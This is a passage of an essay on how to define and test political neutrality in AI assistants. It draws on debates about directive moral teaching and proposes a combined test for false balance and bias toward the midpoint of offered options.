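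In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand treats some value questions as settled and others as open. Hand sorts moral standards into justified (such as keeping promises), controversial (such as not eating meat) and unjustified (such as a ban on gay sex). Factual questions can also be open. Koehler's panel of economists, for example, split over whether a higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

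An assistant that treats all value questions as open will produce false balance on some of them. Fisher and colleagues tested older models on questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, which they wanted the models to answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of cases. This was not always a mistake, because the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which people can reasonably dispute, as well as a ban on slavery.

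Hand's critics doubt that anyone can reliably sort questions into settled and open. David Archard argued that sincere people can disagree endlessly about whether a moral reason is good. Bertucio, drawing on Alasdair MacIntyre, adds that modern societies share no standards for settling moral arguments. In practice, he argues, the majority of teachers, or the loudest, will decide what counts as settled. Dearden himself admitted that serious people may disagree about whether a question is open. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) warns that teachers may mistake controversial standards for settled ones, and *Inquiry without standards* (2020) questions Hand's own examples.

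Hand (2020), in *Directing moral inquiry*, replied that not all moral standards are controversial and that sorting them isn't unreasonably demanding. He defended the criterion again in *Revisited* (2026). He seems right that some moral questions are settled, but the critics have a good point about who does the sorting. Hand classes the ban on gay sex as unjustified, but most teachers in some countries would class it as justified. A developer that sells the same assistant in those countries and elsewhere has to decide which classification to follow.

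Warnick and Smith propose soft-directive teaching as a way to reduce the harm of misclassifying a question. The teacher endorses a position, gives the reasons, and encourages students to look for mistakes in them. They also reject Hand's claim that neutrality suggests a question has no right answer, since a maths teacher can withhold the answer to a problem without suggesting that there isn't one. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts that objection but argues that teachers still have a duty to teach the truth when ignorance is dangerous, as with smoking and cancer. He says they should rely on expert consensus to decide what is known.

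The soft-directive style suits assistants well. An assistant using it might say that standard time is probably healthier than daylight saving time, but that the evidence rests largely on modelling. If the assistant wrongly treats an open question as settled, the user can still see its reasons and challenge them.

Many questions, like the one about carbon taxes, involve both facts and values. Whether a particular gun law would reduce deaths is a factual question, while how much weight to give a right to own guns is a question of values.

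### Applying the definitions to two questions

The table applies each definition to a question with a strong expert consensus, whether humans are causing global warming, and to the gun question.

| Definition | Global warming | Gun control | Can it detect golden mean bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position | Withhold the answer | Recommend nothing | It flags every recommendation, justified or not |
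| Symmetry | Help believers and doubters equally well | Help both sides equally well | No |
| Coverage | Include the doubters if enough people agree with them | Represent all six viewpoints | Only if the answer leaves out other views |
| Balanced approval | Give the answer that believers and doubters both accept | Give the answer that both sides accept | Not reliably |
| Weight of evidence | Say yes | Report the evidence on what gun laws do, and leave the values to the user | Yes, if the best-supported answer is not in the middle |
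| Public opinion | Deny it as often as the public does | Favour stricter laws in about 61% of answers | Only if few people hold the middle position |

An answer on gun control could satisfy most of the definitions by describing the main views fairly, summarising what researchers know about the effects of gun laws, and recommending nothing. It would clearly fail only the definition that requires matching public opinion, because most people favour one side.

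The definitions conflict when a user asks whether global warming is real. An assistant that follows the weight of evidence must give a plain "yes", one that takes no position can't give that answer, and one that matches public opinion must sometimes say "no". Under the symmetry definition, an assistant can say "yes" as long as it says so to everyone, but a paired-prompt test would also penalise it for writing a weaker essay for the doubters' side.

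Of the six definitions, only weight of evidence directly addresses golden mean bias. To use it, a tester must know what the evidence supports, and on many contested questions nobody knows this.

### A combined test

Changing the range of options reveals a pull towards the middle even when nobody knows the right answer, so testers could combine that method with a comparison against the evidence. The following design is a proposal, not an existing test:

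1. Choose factual questions whose best-supported answer lies near one end of the range, others whose answer lies near the middle, and some questions about values. The questions with answers near the middle would expose an assistant that has learned to avoid moderate answers.
2. Before running the test, publish a benchmark for each factual question, with its source, date and margin of error.
3. Ask each question as an undecided user who wants a recommendation or an estimate. Use several ranges of options, drawn at random, and say so in the prompt.
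4. Let the assistant answer in its own words, and score its verdict separately from its coverage of other views.

On factual questions this gives two estimates of the bias b. Suppose a town asks how many deaths a year its power station causes, and the best study supports 10. One version of the question offers a range from 0 to 60, with its midpoint at 30, and another offers 0 to 120, with its midpoint at 60. An assistant answers 18 to the first and 30 to the second. Its answer rose by 12 when the midpoint rose by 30, so b = 12/30 = 0.4. The benchmark gives a separate estimate from each answer:

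b = (answer − benchmark)/(midpoint − benchmark)

This is (18 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.4 for the first version and (30 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.4 for the second. The estimates agree, as they would if there were a pull towards the middle of the options. As in the road budget example, testers should also include a version with an evenly widened range.

Suppose another assistant answers 18 both times. The options have no effect on its answer, so the first method gives a b of 0, but the answer is still well above the benchmark. The assistant may have a fixed idea of what a moderate answer is, perhaps from the local debate, or it may rely on an older study. A tester who only changed the options would miss this error, and one who only used the benchmark might mistake it for a pull towards the midpoint.

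Detecting a small bias requires many answers. A b of 0.1 would move the average answer by only three deaths between the two versions. If an assistant's repeated answers had a standard deviation of 10 deaths, testers would need about 175 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Scoring coverage separately from the verdict distinguishes false balance from golden mean bias. *Coordinates of Capability* likewise recommends separate measures for a model's central position, the spread of its outputs and its coverage. If the study is sound, an answer that gives the company's and the campaigners' figures equal space, with no verdict, shows false balance. An answer that describes every estimate accurately and then recommends the midpoint has excellent coverage but a biased verdict, which a single combined score could hide.

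Testers should publish the length of the answers next to the coverage scores, so readers can see whether a model simply wrote more. They should also repeat some questions with a user who reveals an opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs, and a test with only neutral users would miss this.

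Human coders should check a sample of the scores, since AI judges can differ as much as Claude and DeepSeek did. The measurement that depends on changing the options is less vulnerable to this problem, because a judge that scores every verdict five deaths too high makes the same error for both versions, and subtracting one score from the other removes it.

Value questions have no benchmark, so testers can measure only which positions an answer covers and how the answer changes when the options change. This would be enough to detect the bias in the assistant whose recommended number of refugees rose when the larger plan's number was increased.

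### Is choosing a benchmark a political act?

Critics can object that whoever chooses the benchmark decides which assistants look biased. Bertucio's argument about teachers applies here, since the "best-supported answer" may just be the one the testers believe. Coverage scores have a similar problem because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, a list of viewpoints depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible.

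Choosing a benchmark is at least partly political, but testers can't avoid a political choice by leaving the benchmark out. A symmetry test still assumes that both sides deserve equally good treatment, which favours people who wrongly claim that vaccines cause autism.

Testers can limit how much depends on the choice of benchmark. When they change the options, they don't need a benchmark. For example, a company that says its power station kills nobody and campaigners who say it kills 50 people a year will both calculate b = 0.4 from answers of 18 and 30.

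To compare an assistant's answers with the evidence, testers could ask people from opposing camps to propose benchmarks, then publish the results under each. If the assistant leans towards the middle under every benchmark, the disagreement over benchmarks doesn't affect the conclusion. Otherwise, readers should know that the result depends on the benchmark. Testers could also include questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the outcome of a clinical trial that is still running. One surprising outcome would prove little, but errors towards the middle on a hundred such questions would be hard to attribute to the testers' politics.

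Testers need to choose questions with the same care. If conservatives tended to doubt the experts on every settled question in a test, an assistant drawn to the middle would appear to lean right. Testers could balance questions on global warming with questions on the safety of nuclear power, which people on the left are more likely to doubt.

Testers would still have to make some political choices, such as which subjects deserve a question. If testers publish the questions, the benchmarks and the assistants' full answers, critics can substitute their own benchmarks and recalculate the scores.
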